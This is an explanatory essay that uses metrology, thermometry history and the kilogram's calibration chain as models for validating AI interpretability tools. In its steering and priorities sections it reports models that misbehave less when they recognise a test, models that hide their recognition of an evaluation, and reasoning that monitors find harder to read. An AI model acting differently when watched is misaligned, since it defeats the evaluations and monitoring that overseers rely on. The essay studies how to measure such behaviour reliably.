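# Calibration chains and inter-laboratory comparison as models for validating AI interpretability

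## Measurement standards and interpretability tools: the background

Metrology, the science of measurement, concerns how one laboratory can rely on another's measurement of a length, a mass or a blood-sugar level without repeating it. Metrologists link each result to an agreed reference, state how far off it could be, and have several laboratories measure the same thing and compare their results.

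Interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks, the learned programs behind today's AI systems. Developers train these networks on data instead of writing their inner workings by hand, so finding out how a network arrives at its output means investigating it after training. Many groups now do this work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is a survey of the field written by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, MIT and at least ten other organisations.

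When one interpretability group reports that a model contains a feature (an internal signal that stands for one concept), a circuit (a set of parts that together carry out a behaviour) or a hidden aim, a second laboratory needs grounds for relying on that report. Physical laboratories faced the same problem with temperature and mass, and their solution has a precise vocabulary.

### The vocabulary of measurement

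The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a body of eight international organisations, publishes the standard definitions of measurement terms in its International Vocabulary of Metrology, whose third edition dates from 2008. A kitchen scale can illustrate most of these definitions.

The measurand is the quantity someone intends to measure. For a baker it may be the mass of the flour, which differs from the number on the display if the bowl's mass is included. Under JCGM's entry *measurand*, a proper specification also describes the state of the object, so the baker should say whether the flour is dry or damp. JCGM adds that measuring can change the object. For example, a tyre gauge lets out a little air, so the reading is slightly lower than the original pressure, and the driver has to correct for the loss if it matters.

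Calibration establishes how an instrument's readings relate to the known values of a standard, where both the readings and the values have uncertainties. JCGM divides it into two steps. For example, a baker might first put certified weights of 500 and 1,000 grams on a scale, read 506 and 1,012, and find that the scale reads 1.2 per cent high. The second step uses that relation to turn later readings into results. When a bag of flour gives 759, the baker divides by 1.012 and gets 750 grams.

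Measurement uncertainty is a stated range or spread of values that could reasonably be attributed to the quantity being measured. A reading of 750 grams might have an uncertainty of plus or minus 2 grams, because the certified values of the test weights are themselves uncertain, the display rounds to whole grams and the reading fluctuates. Independent contributions are combined by adding their squares and taking the square root, so the largest one dominates.

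Repeatability is the agreement among readings when the baker weighs the same bag five times in a row on the same scale. Reproducibility is the agreement among readings when four neighbours weigh that bag on their own scales. Readings can be highly repeatable and still wrong, since an uncalibrated scale may give 759 grams every time.

A reference material is a stable, uniform item with an established property, which laboratories use to calibrate or check instruments. Aquarium owners use one when they dip a pH meter into a buffer solution of known acidity. *Metrological Traceability*, a guide by Possolo, Bruce and Watters from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mentions a ginger extract that NIST sells with values for several of its compounds. A certified reference material comes with a certificate that gives the value, its uncertainty and the calibration chain behind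 it. Certificates can be revised, as when NIST reissued its 1999 certificate for a cast iron in 2019 after re-evaluating the uncertainties. A check on a reference material applies to ordinary samples only if the material is commutable, which means that measurement procedures respond to it as they do to those samples.

In an inter-laboratory comparison, or round robin, several laboratories measure the same or similar items and compare results. For example, an organiser sends each laboratory that tests drinking water a bottle from the same batch and collects their lead measurements.

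JCGM's entry *metrological traceability* says that a measurement result has this property when a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" links it to a reference and every calibration in the chain adds to the uncertainty. The baker's chain runs from the flour to the test weights, then to the standards of the laboratory that certified them, and finally to a national standard of mass.

Traceability is a property of the measurement result, here the 750 grams, and not of the scale or the kitchen. Using an instrument that NIST has calibrated therefore does not make a result traceable to NIST's standards, as Possolo and colleagues explain. Whoever provides the result has to document the measurement process and describe the calibration chain, and whoever uses it has to judge whether the claim of traceability holds. People do speak of "instrument traceability", but JCGM points out that this phrase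 refers to the history of an item, which is a different concept.

According to JCGM, traceability does not ensure that nobody made a mistake or that the uncertainty is small enough for a given purpose, so even a perfectly documented chain can end in a result too uncertain to use.

The reference at the top of the chain need not be an SI unit such as the kilogram. In a 2018 joint declaration, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) and three other international bodies accepted alternatives where traceability to the SI is not yet feasible. These include certified reference materials, reference procedures and consensus standards; examples include hardness scales and the World Health Organization's reference standards. An alternative must be clearly described, accepted by users as fit for its purpose and supported by suitable comparisons. This matters for neural networks because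 no unit of "deception" exists or is in prospect, so any reference for such a property would have to rest on agreement, as the hardness scales do.

Another difficulty is that many interpretability findings contain no quantity. A note to JCGM's entry *measurement* excludes nominal properties, such as blood group, which differ in kind and have no size or order. "This model has a hidden aim" seems to describe another such property. Metrologists are now extending their vocabulary to cover these cases. ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), a draft fourth edition that went to a vote between April and July 2026, has a new chapter on nominal properties, adapted mainly from the terminology of clinical laboratories. The draft says that one "examines" a nominal property, and it defines examination calibration, examination uncertainty and examination traceability as counterparts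 of the older terms. The scheme can therefore cover a yes-or-no finding about a model. The finding's uncertainty would most naturally be expressed as error rates, meaning how often the procedure reports a hidden aim in models that have none and how often it misses one that is there.

### What interpretability tools read

A neural network is a series of arithmetic steps arranged in layers. Training sets its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. When a language model processes a text, each layer produces a list of intermediate numbers, called activations, for each word or piece of a word. All the tools below start from these activations.

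Anyone with a copy of the model can read an activation exactly. If the measurand is just "the value of unit 1,204 in layer 12 on this prompt", two laboratories with the same file will get the same number, apart from rounding. Interpretability has an advantage here over chemistry, where samples decay and no two bottles are quite alike. The difficulty lies in inferring from that number what the model represents or intends. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, classes reading weights as direct measurement, like reading a voltage, but adds that the significance of such raw values for a model's capabilities or behaviour may stay unclear. Perrier also borrows a distinction from the philosophy of measurement between an instrument's indication, which is the raw reading, and the measurement outcome, which is the property someone infers from that reading using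 a model of the measurement process.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a label, such as whether the sentence the model has just read is true. The probe gives each input a score, and researchers measure its accuracy on a test set. That accuracy shows only that a classifier can extract the label from the activations. It does not establish whether the model represents truth, which is the obvious measurand. The model may not use the information, and the probe may have learned something that merely accompanies truth in the training examples, such as familiar wording.

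Sparse autoencoders address a problem found in early studies, which is that some neurons, the single units of a network, seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rebuild the activations of the first from a long list of directions, using only a few at a time. The list is called a feature dictionary, and each direction in it should stand for one concept. A related tool, the transcoder, imitates what a layer computes instead of rebuilding its activations. The output is a strength for each feature on each word, usually with an English label that a person or another model has written after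 looking at examples.

Researchers have not settled what the measurand is. If superposition is right, the features are the real contents of the network and the dictionary is an attempt to list them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread its founding evidence. Much of that evidence came from the image model InceptionV1, in which almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change in model size or training data, Cammarata finds that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. On this account, researchers should study the neurons themselves, and a dictionary is a second object between them and the network. Two laboratories on different sides would describe the same model in terms that do not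 translate into each other, and calibration could not help until they agreed on what they were measuring.

Activation patching tests cause and effect. Researchers run a model on two prompts, copy one activation from the first run into the second, and watch how the output moves. Take "The Eiffel Tower stands in" and "The Colosseum stands in", and let *m* be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". Suppose *m* is 4 on the first prompt and −4 on the second, and rises to 2 when the Eiffel Tower activation goes into the Colosseum run. The usual summary is the share of the gap that the patch restores:

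(*m* patched − *m* second) / (*m* first − *m* second) = (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75

A value of 0 means the component made no difference, and a value of 1 means it accounted for all of the difference. The measurand is this component's causal contribution to this score on this pair of prompts. Reports often shorten that to "the component stores the location of landmarks", a much broader claim that would need evidence from many more prompts.

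Ablation is a blunter method, in which the researcher removes a component by setting its activation to zero or to its average and records how much performance drops. Like a tyre gauge that lets out air, ablation changes what it measures, but more severely. Zero may be a value that the component never takes in normal use, and other parts of the network may take over some of its work. Zeroing and averaging can give different drops, each a correct answer to a slightly different question. Researchers who patch or ablate many components in turn often report a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that they consider responsible for a particular behaviour. Others draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. Stating an uncertainty for either of these structures is harder than for a number.

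Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations, or subtracting one, while the model runs. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0 per cent, apparently because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. In metrological terms, the test had disturbed the object being measured, and the steering was a correction for that disturbance. The measurand was the rate at which the model would misbehave if it did not think it was being tested. Nanda and colleagues describe the correction as partial, so that rate may differ from 8 per cent. It would help to know how the figure changes with the strength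 of the subtraction, and whether another team's version of the direction gives the same result.

The newest tools produce explanations in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where it revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as an evaluation without mentioning this in its output. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward faithful or even readable descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the descriptions nonetheless become more informative during training, and they corroborated their audit findings with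 independent methods. Corroboration was sensible because a description's fluency does not indicate its reliability, and the reconstruction error does not measure whether the description is true.

### Treating AI as something to measure

The kitchen thermometer is a useful standard for judging all of these tools. It gives a single number that means the same thing to any two cooks. People can also use its readings to predict that when a hot object touches a cold one, the hot one will cool and the cold one will warm, whatever they are made of. A device that had learned to imitate people's descriptions of how hot things feel would be much less useful, because its output would be as vague as the descriptions. English labels on features have a similar problem. They become more like thermometer readings to the extent that they support predictions anyone can check about what the model will do on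 new inputs.

Perrier's paper is the most direct attempt to bring measurement theory to AI as a whole. Perrier argues that research on evaluating AI "has little in the way of metrology", so one group's figures for robustness or interpretability cannot be compared with another's. The paper divides an AI system into five layers: the physical hardware, the supporting software, the model with its weights, the behaviour on tasks, and the wider context in which systems interact with people and each other. These layers call for different methods. Power draw and voltage suit ordinary metrology, with calibration chains up to the SI. Assessing claims that a model is scheming or colluding is closer to psychometrics, in which psychologists infer traits that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, from patterns of answers.

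Interpretability falls between physical and psychological measurement. The activations it starts from are as exact as a hardware reading, but its conclusions often concern the sort of trait that psychologists infer. A chain of calibrations could in principle cover the first steps from activation to conclusion. The later steps need evidence of what psychologists call validity, meaning that the inferred property exists and the procedure tracks it.

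Perrier also asks which kind of scale a number belongs to. A leaderboard gives an ordinal scale, on which one model ranks above another by an unknown distance. Energy use has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. This distinction is also useful for feature dictionaries. If a feature for flattery has strength 6 in one laboratory's dictionary and its nearest counterpart has strength 3 in another's, the first laboratory has not necessarily found twice as much flattery. The units depend on how each team trained and scaled its autoencoder, so the two figures are not comparable without a common standard.

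The paper is an extended abstract, and Perrier calls its examples tentative. It proposes no reference material for interpretability, and the obstacles it lists include real doubt about whether the circuit formalism can represent some behaviours faithfully. It makes a good case that AI needs a theory of measurement, but leaves open whether one is possible for the properties that matter most for safety.

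### Why the question is pressing

For years, mistakes in interpretability mostly wasted other researchers' time. They are beginning to have wider effects as companies use the tools in practice. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how networks work and towards research that can help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The natural alternative is to inspect the model's activations. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that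 translate internal activity into text, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

That judgement is about measurement quality, and an outsider can do little with it without knowing how often the monitors miss what they should catch, how often they raise false alarms, which models these figures cover, and who checked them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes a similar view of monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026), published a day before Lindsey's post, describes many of the techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood.

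Some researchers would reply that practical success is the better test. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that their team had also given up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of solving concrete problems and measuring progress by empirical feedback. A tool that exposes a broken safety test, as steering did with Sonnet 4.5, is useful whether or not anyone can trace its output to a standard. This is a strong argument, and people used thermometers long before they had a theory of temperature. But such success mainly convinces the people who saw it. A regulator or rival laboratory that is told "roughly 8 per cent" needs reason to believe it would have found about the same figure, and practical success can provide that reason only where somebody independently knows the right answer.

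### Five questions for any interpretability result

Metrological practice suggests five things to ask when a laboratory offers an interpretability finding to others.

1. What is the reference? It may be a reference model, that is, a neural network with known or agreed contents, or it may be an agreed procedure. Sometimes it is only an earlier result by another team, and then agreement shows consistency and no more.

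2. Do the researchers state an uncertainty? For a number this means a range that covers the choices they made along the way as well as random scatter. For a yes-or-no finding it means error rates.

3. How many laboratories took part? A single laboratory can establish repeatability, but reproducibility in the sense that matters to outsiders takes at least two.

4. How independent were they? Two teams that share code, a feature dictionary or training data can share a mistake, and their agreement will then look like confirmation.

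5. Were they blind to the answer? In a blind analysis someone withholds the information that would reveal the answer until the analysts have finished. Interpretability needs this more than most fields do, since a researcher who already knows what a model is hiding can nearly always find some feature whose label seems to fit.

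## Early thermometers: testing an instrument without a known true value

Calibration requires known values, and nobody knows the true contents of a trained neural network. A critic can therefore object that interpretability has nothing to calibrate against, so the comparison with metrology fails. Sharkey and colleagues partly agree, noting that researchers can obtain a true explanation of a toy network with hand-written weights, but that for other networks it is often hard to tell a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one.

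Thermometry began in the same position. In 1700 nobody knew the true temperature of anything, and no existing thermometer could supply it. Hasok Chang, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, reconstructs how scientists overcame this problem in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). NYU's lecture slides, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, reproduce many of the book's tables and quotations, and Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* summarizes the book's argument plainly.

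### Fixed points

In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that every thermometer maker kept a private standard, "without any agreement or reference to one another". A reading of 40 on one maker's thermometer could not be compared with a reading on another's. The remedy was a fixed point, a phenomenon that always occurs at the same temperature and that any maker can use to mark a scale. Early proposals included melting butter, the temperature of the Paris Observatory's cellars and, from Isaac Newton, the heat of blood. But checking that such a phenomenon always occurs at the same temperature seems to require a thermometer.

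The temperature of boiling water was a promising candidate for a fixed point, but it was hard to pin to one value. Granados Mateo reports that when the Royal Society appointed a committee on the subject in 1776, the boiling points on even the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. Air pressure explained part of this, and the committee could deal with it by specifying a standard pressure. The temperature also depended on how the water boiled. Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, found that water warmed by more than a degree between the first bubbles and a full boil. He then spent four weeks shaking a flask to drive out the dissolved air, and the airless water reached 112.2 °C before it boiled explosively. In 1812 Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac measured a boiling point of 101.2 °C in a glass vessel and 100 °C in a metal one, and found that throwing iron filings into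 the glass vessel lowered the boiling point there to 100 °C.

Henry Cavendish, who chaired the committee, recommended keeping the thermometer out of the water and exposing it only to the steam. This worked much better. When François Marcet heated water past 105 °C in 1842, the steam was only a few tenths of a degree above 100. But around 1880 John Aitken discovered that steam can stay a gas below its usual condensing temperature if there is no dust. The steam point had seemed fixed because experimenters had used ordinary air, which is dusty.

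Scientists therefore had a usable fixed point a century before they understood why it stayed fixed. They obtained it by specifying the pressure, the vessel and the position of the thermometer. Chang concludes that if defensible fixed points do not occur naturally, "they must be manufactured".

### The problem of nomic measurement

Two fixed points give two marks on a glass tube. A maker who divides the space between them into 100 equal parts assumes that the liquid expands evenly as it warms. Liquids differ in how they expand, as these readings in degrees Celsius from Chang's book show. Each row compares three thermometers under the same conditions.

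| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The three thermometers agree exactly at both ends of the scale, where their makers set them. In the middle, all three differ, with the mercury and water thermometers 24 degrees apart, so at most one can be right.

Chang calls this difficulty the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "concerning laws"). NYU's slides set it out in four steps. A scientist wants to measure a quantity X, here temperature. X is not directly observable, so the scientist infers it from an observable quantity Y, here the height of the liquid. The inference needs a law, X = *f*(Y). But finding or testing *f* by experiment requires values of X to compare with the values of Y, and the thermometer was supposed to provide those values of X.

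De Luc tried to get round the lack of a known true value by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water. He expected the mixture's temperature to be exactly halfway between the two, or 40 on his scale, where water boiled at 80. A mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2, and De Luc concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers. But his calculation assumes that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree it warms. John Dalton objected in 1808 that until someone settled whether this was true, such mixtures were of little use for finding the true mean. One theory of heat at the time implied that the mixture was hotter than De Luc calculated, and another implied that it was cooler.

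### Regnault's test of comparability

Henri Victor Regnault, a French experimentalist who published the decisive results in 1847, required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other. He varied the kind of glass in mercury thermometers and the density of the air in air thermometers, neither of which should make a difference to the temperature. He then compared the readings within each type under the same conditions. If the thermometers disagreed, the whole type was unfit to serve as a standard, because they could not all be right and nothing showed which of them was.

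The test uses no theory of heat, but it does assume what Chang calls the principle of single value: a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. According to Chang, neither logic nor experience can prove this principle, but people cannot accept as real anything that violates it.

Regnault's mercury thermometers all read 100 °C at the boiling point but disagreed at higher temperatures. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal from Choisy-le-Roi read 360.5 °C and one made of ordinary glass read 354.0 °C. Two air thermometers agreed much more closely, staying within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 °C even though Regnault had filled one to about three-quarters of the pressure of the other. From then on, he used only air thermometers above 100 °C.

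Agreement among air thermometers did not prove that they read true temperatures, because all thermometers of one type could be wrong in the same way. The comparability test can also fail to single out one type. A thermometer filled with another gas read 317.7 where the air thermometer read 320.7. If thermometers within each type had agreed perfectly, comparability could not have settled which type was right. If every type had failed the test, there would have been no standard.

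### How a crude standard supports a better one

Regnault's air apparatus used mercury thermometers, the type that had failed, to measure the temperature of the air in some thin connecting tubes. Chang defends this because the tubes held too little air for errors there to matter much, and because Regnault judged the apparatus by whether its final readings agreed.

Chang calls this kind of process epistemic iteration, in which each stage of knowledge builds on an earlier one and can then correct it. Thermometry started from the sensation of hot and cold. People next built thermoscopes, tubes of fluid with no numbers that showed only whether something was hotter or colder, and trusted them because they mostly agreed with touch. People could then use thermoscopes to correct touch. Someone who puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then both in lukewarm water, will feel two different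 temperatures, but the fluid in a thermoscope will stand at the same level throughout the lukewarm water. Numbered thermometers came later, with fixed points that thermoscopes had helped identify.

A problem that Daniel Fahrenheit met shows how an answer can improve without a correct starting point. When an experimenter mixes two liquids to find the temperature of the mixture, the vessel's own temperature spoils the result. The vessel should start at the temperature of the mixture, which is unknown. Chang suggests starting it halfway between the two liquids, measuring the mixture, bringing the vessel to that reading and repeating the experiment until the error is small enough. NYU's slides compare iteration to Newton's method for finding where a function *f* equals zero, in which each guess *x*ₙ yields the next by

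*x*ₙ₊₁ = *x*ₙ − *f*(*x*ₙ) / *f*′(*x*ₙ)

Newton's method fails if the first guess is too far out, and a science could presumably fail for the same reason.

Checking measurements of extreme cold required different kinds of thermometer. In Siberia in the 1730s, Johann Gmelin recorded a false reading of −120 °F because the mercury in his thermometer had frozen. In 1837 Claude Pouillet used a thermocouple, which measures temperature from the electric current at a heated junction of two metals. He first showed that it agreed with an air thermometer down to the temperature of a paste of solid carbon dioxide and ether. He then used it to measure the freezing point of mercury as −40.5 °C, and six alcohol thermometers all gave readings within half a degree of that. The three kinds of thermometer rely on gas expansion, liquid expansion and electric current, which have little in common, so it would be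 odd if all three were wrong by the same amount.

Agreement between methods was a rougher guide in very hot kilns. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured their heat by how much pieces of clay shrank, and his conversion to Fahrenheit put the melting point of silver at 4,717 degrees. Critics used other methods, such as melting ice and the expansion of platinum, and most of their figures for silver fell between about 1,680 and 2,240. The modern value is about 1,763. Chang argues that each rival method was nonetheless as poorly founded as the clay, and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other.

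William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) later defined an absolute temperature that did not depend on any particular substance. *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* records that his experiments with James Joule then established that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with it in practice. The strongest evidence for Regnault's choice therefore came after scientists were already relying on it.

### The same steps for neural networks

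People built trustworthy thermometers without knowing any true temperature in advance, which answers the simple form of the objection. Interpretability would need counterparts to the three things they used instead.

A fixed point would be a condition that any laboratory can recreate and in which everyone agrees whether a property is present. For a tool meant to detect lying, researchers might take questions that a model reliably answers correctly and instruct it to answer truthfully in one run and falsely in another. De Luc's experience suggests that lying on instruction, playing a character and repeating a common misconception may turn out to be as different as gentle and explosive boiling, and that laboratories would then have to specify the condition more exactly.

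In a comparability test, a laboratory would train several feature dictionaries on the same network by the same method, changing only the random starting values and the sample of text. It would then check whether they give the same answer to a question fixed beforehand, such as which of 1,000 prompts contain flattery. Dictionaries differ from run to run, but the test requires them to agree only in the reading that someone intends to use, not feature by feature. They must all be trained on the same copy of the network, because two tools that disagree about separately trained networks may both be right. According to *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026), a claim about mechanism can be true of one network and false of another trained by the same recipe, and it can switch between true and false during a single network's training while the network's accuracy stays the same.

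Finding independent interpretability methods is harder than it looks. Probes, feature dictionaries and steering usually rely on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction in a network's activations. If that assumption is wrong for some concept, all three could give wrong results. Because they share it, they are more like three mercury thermometers than like Pouillet's instruments. Ablating a whole component, or predicting the model's behavior on new inputs, would be a more independent check.

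Interpretability researchers also have an advantage over Regnault, because they can run the network and intervene on any part of it. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) uses this to judge an interpretation against the network. It lists axioms that a valid interpretation should satisfy and measures how far an interpretation falls short of them with error values, written ε. It applies the axioms to two small models, one trained on a type of logic problem and the other on modular addition (clock arithmetic). The error values could serve as a stated uncertainty, but they don't show whether the interpretation would hold outside the tasks on which researchers tested it.

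### Where the analogy may fail

Regnault's test rests on the principle of single value. Temperature turned out to be one quantity on one scale, but "what a model represents" may be many things, in which case the principle would not hold. *Projection and Invariance in Scientific Explanation* (2026) argues that different ways of simplifying the same domain can each reveal something real without either being wrong. Two dictionaries could differ for that reason, as a road map and a geological map do. Behaviour will not always settle such a disagreement, because different mechanisms can produce equal predictions, a point that *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) develops mathematically. A laboratory should therefore apply the test to narrow questions that can have only one answer, such as whether removing a component changes a particular output.

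Philosophers have also disputed how much agreement proves. Jalloh (2024), in *Calibrating The Theory of Model Mediated Measurement*, points out that two instruments may agree because they share an error, or because they measure different quantities that happen to move together. Calibrating one against the other assumes that they measure the same thing, so their agreement is not independent evidence that they do. The risk is greatest when a new instrument is used outside the range where the old one could check it. Interpretability researchers take that risk whenever they validate a tool on a small model and use it on a large one. Jalloh's remedy is dimensional analysis, the rule that a mass can equal only a mass and a length only a length. It offers little help in interpretability, because the strength of a feature has no physical dimension.

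Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, trusts agreement more, provided that the methods rest on different theories and yield precise numbers. Jean Perrin calculated Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole, from Brownian motion, the random jitter of small particles in a fluid. Robert Millikan obtained a similar value from charged oil drops, an experiment in which that jitter was only noise. This seems to me a sound defence of physics, but it transfers poorly to yes-or-no findings, which Isaac's definition of measurement excludes. Two methods that give random answers will agree about once in 100 tries if there are 100 possible values, but about half the time if the only options are "hidden aim" and "no hidden aim".

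Some concepts may be impossible to standardise. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, doubts that iteration will work for well-being questionnaires as it did for thermometers, partly because deciding what counts as well-being involves ethical judgement that varies with context. Chang and Barwich (2015), in *Sensory Measurements*, are more optimistic and apply epistemic iteration to all measurements, including tests of people's sense of smell. "Deception" is probably more like well-being than temperature, whereas the effect of one model component on one output is much closer to a physical quantity.

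*My number 1 epistemology book recommendation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, praises Chang's book for showing how researchers can start without foundations and repair them later, but warns that classical physics offers regularities that most fields lack. One commenter adds that temperature is unusually easy to measure because objects in contact eventually reach the same temperature, so almost any object can act as a thermometer. Nothing inside a neural network is known to behave this way. Another commenter expects theories of AI agents to look more like biology than physics.

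*What makes a good measurement device* adds, in a comment by its author, that "we do not get to choose the ontology", meaning that researchers have to discover which properties are natural to measure. Thermometry changed what people thought they were measuring. It helped scientists separate temperature from heat, as *The Problem of Coordination* (2025) notes. A laboratory trying to build a gauge for deception may likewise find that it needs two or three, none of which measures quite what "deception" meant at the start.

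## The kilogram: a calibration chain and repeated comparisons between institutes

Metrologists who measure mass have an exact definition that they can apply in a laboratory, whereas Regnault had to judge his thermometers without one for temperature. From 1889 a kilogram was the mass of one platinum-iridium cylinder, the International Prototype of the Kilogram, which BIPM keeps at Sèvres in France. Since 20 May 2019 the kilogram has been defined by a fixed value of the Planck constant, which relates a photon's energy to its frequency. Any national institute can in principle build an experiment that uses this value to produce a kilogram. Several have done so with great care, but some of their kilograms differed by more than the stated uncertainties could explain.

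### From the Planck constant to a pharmacy balance

Nobody can put the Planck constant on a balance, so the first link is a realisation experiment, which connects the definition to a physical object. CCM's *Guide to the Consensus Value of the kilogram* (2025) describes two methods. (CCM is the Consultative Committee for Mass and Related Quantities, the international committee that coordinates this work.)

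A Kibble balance compares an object's weight with an electromagnetic force. The operator runs a current *I* through a coil in a magnetic field until the force on the coil supports the object. If *B* is the strength of the field, *L* the length of the wire and *g* the local acceleration due to gravity, then

*mg* = *BLI*

*B* and *L* are hard to measure well. The operator therefore also moves the coil through the same field at speed *v* and records the voltage *V* that the movement produces, which equals *BLv*. Dividing one equation by the other removes both awkward quantities:

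*m* = *VI* / (*gv*)

Quantum standards for voltage and resistance tie *VI* to the Planck constant, lasers measure the speed, and a gravimeter measures *g*. The operator documents each measurement with its uncertainty.

The X-ray crystal density method starts from a nearly perfect sphere of silicon, about 94 millimetres across and made almost entirely of one isotope. The atoms form a lattice of cubes with eight atoms per cube, so the number of atoms is eight times the sphere's volume divided by *a*³, where *a* is the side of a cube. Experimenters multiply this number by the mass of one atom, which they derive from the Planck constant, and then correct for crystal defects and for the thin layers of oxide and other matter on the surface. Like Pouillet's thermometers, the two methods have little in common, except that both rely on the Planck constant.

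The second link transfers the value to a metal kilogram. France's institute, LNE, first determines the mass of a 500-gram weight in its Kibble balance. It then calibrates a second 500-gram weight against the first in a mass comparator, a balance that measures very small differences in mass. Finally, it compares a 1-kilogram standard with the two 500-gram weights together. *Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) lists the dates, weights and surroundings (air or vacuum) for steps like these.

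For the third link, countries still take the kilogram from BIPM rather than from their own experiments. BIPM uses twelve platinum-iridium working standards to maintain an agreed average of all the experiments. *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram* (Stock and Davidson, 2026) explains that BIPM sorts the twelve by how often it uses them, because handling can change the mass of a metal cylinder. Six calibrate other countries' standards throughout the year. Another three are used once a year to check those six. The last three are used only once every five years, after cleaning and washing, to check the previous three. A national institute that sends BIPM its platinum-iridium kilogram gets back a value with a standard uncertainty of 21 micrograms, or 21 parts in a billion, according to *Dissemination of the kilogram following its redefinition* (Stock, Davidson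 and Fang, 2022).

At the fourth link, the national institute calibrates a commercial laboratory's steel weights, usually in air. Air buoys up a large object more than a small one. A typical steel kilogram in BIPM's reports is a cylinder 54 millimetres wide and high, compared with 39 for a platinum-iridium one, so it displaces about 77 cubic centimetres more air and seems about 90 milligrams lighter. That difference is more than 4,000 times the uncertainty on the BIPM certificate, so the institute has to know the density of the air and correct for buoyancy. The weight's new certificate gives its value, the uncertainty and the reference they are based on. CCM's *Calculation of the Consensus Value for the Kilogram 2026* (2026) suggests a sentence for certificates that names the agreed average in force from 1 March 2026.

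Finally, a technician puts the certified weight on a shop's or pharmacy's balance and records the display's error. A few micrograms make no difference to a shop scale that rounds to the gram. They matter more in drug research and production, where people weigh milligrams. Calibrators reach such small weights by working down from the kilogram, and by 1 milligram the uncertainty is around 0.1 per cent. Stock, Davidson and Fang think this is enough to affect research conclusions and how well a drug works.

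### How the uncertainties add up

Each link contributes a standard uncertainty *u*, roughly the typical size of its error. Independent uncertainties combine as they did for the kitchen scale:

*u* = √(*u*₁² + *u*₂² + *u*₃² + …)

In an invented example, the national standard has an uncertainty of 20 micrograms, the comparison with the calibration laboratory's weight adds 15, and the final weighing adds 30. The total uncertainty, *u*, is √(400 + 225 + 900), or about 39 micrograms, which is less than the plain sum of 65 because independent errors partly cancel. Certificates usually state the expanded uncertainty, *U* = 2*u*, here about 78 micrograms. The true value should lie within that distance of the result about 95 per cent of the time. Reducing the largest contribution helps most here, since halving the 30 would lower the total to about 29 micrograms, while removing the 15 entirely would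 lower it only to about 36.

BIPM's uncertainties for weighing other institutes' kilograms in 2025 follow the same pattern. The position of a weight in the comparator contributes 1 microgram, its centre of gravity 0.2, random scatter 0.5 and drift in the reference weight 1, for a combined uncertainty of 1.5 micrograms. Relating the reference weight to the Planck constant introduces three more components, of 1, 6 and 10 micrograms, which raise the combined uncertainty to 12.

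Those last three contributions are the same for every kilogram that BIPM weighed, so they shift all the results together and cannot explain a difference between two institutes. Stock and colleagues note that, for a comparison, the BIPM unit "has to be stable, but not accurate". As with Regnault's air thermometers, the comparison cannot reveal an error that all the participants share.

### How national institutes check one another

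A sound calibration chain in one country is of limited use to an exporter whose customers rely on another country's institute. Institutes therefore demonstrate that their standards are equivalent and accept each other's calibration certificates under the Mutual Recognition Arrangement of the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM MRA). According to BIPM's *The CIPM MRA database (KCDB)*, an institute must publish the measurements it offers and their uncertainties, have other institutes review these claims, and support them with comparison results. It must also run a quality system that its peers have reviewed. Anyone can look up the results in a free database.

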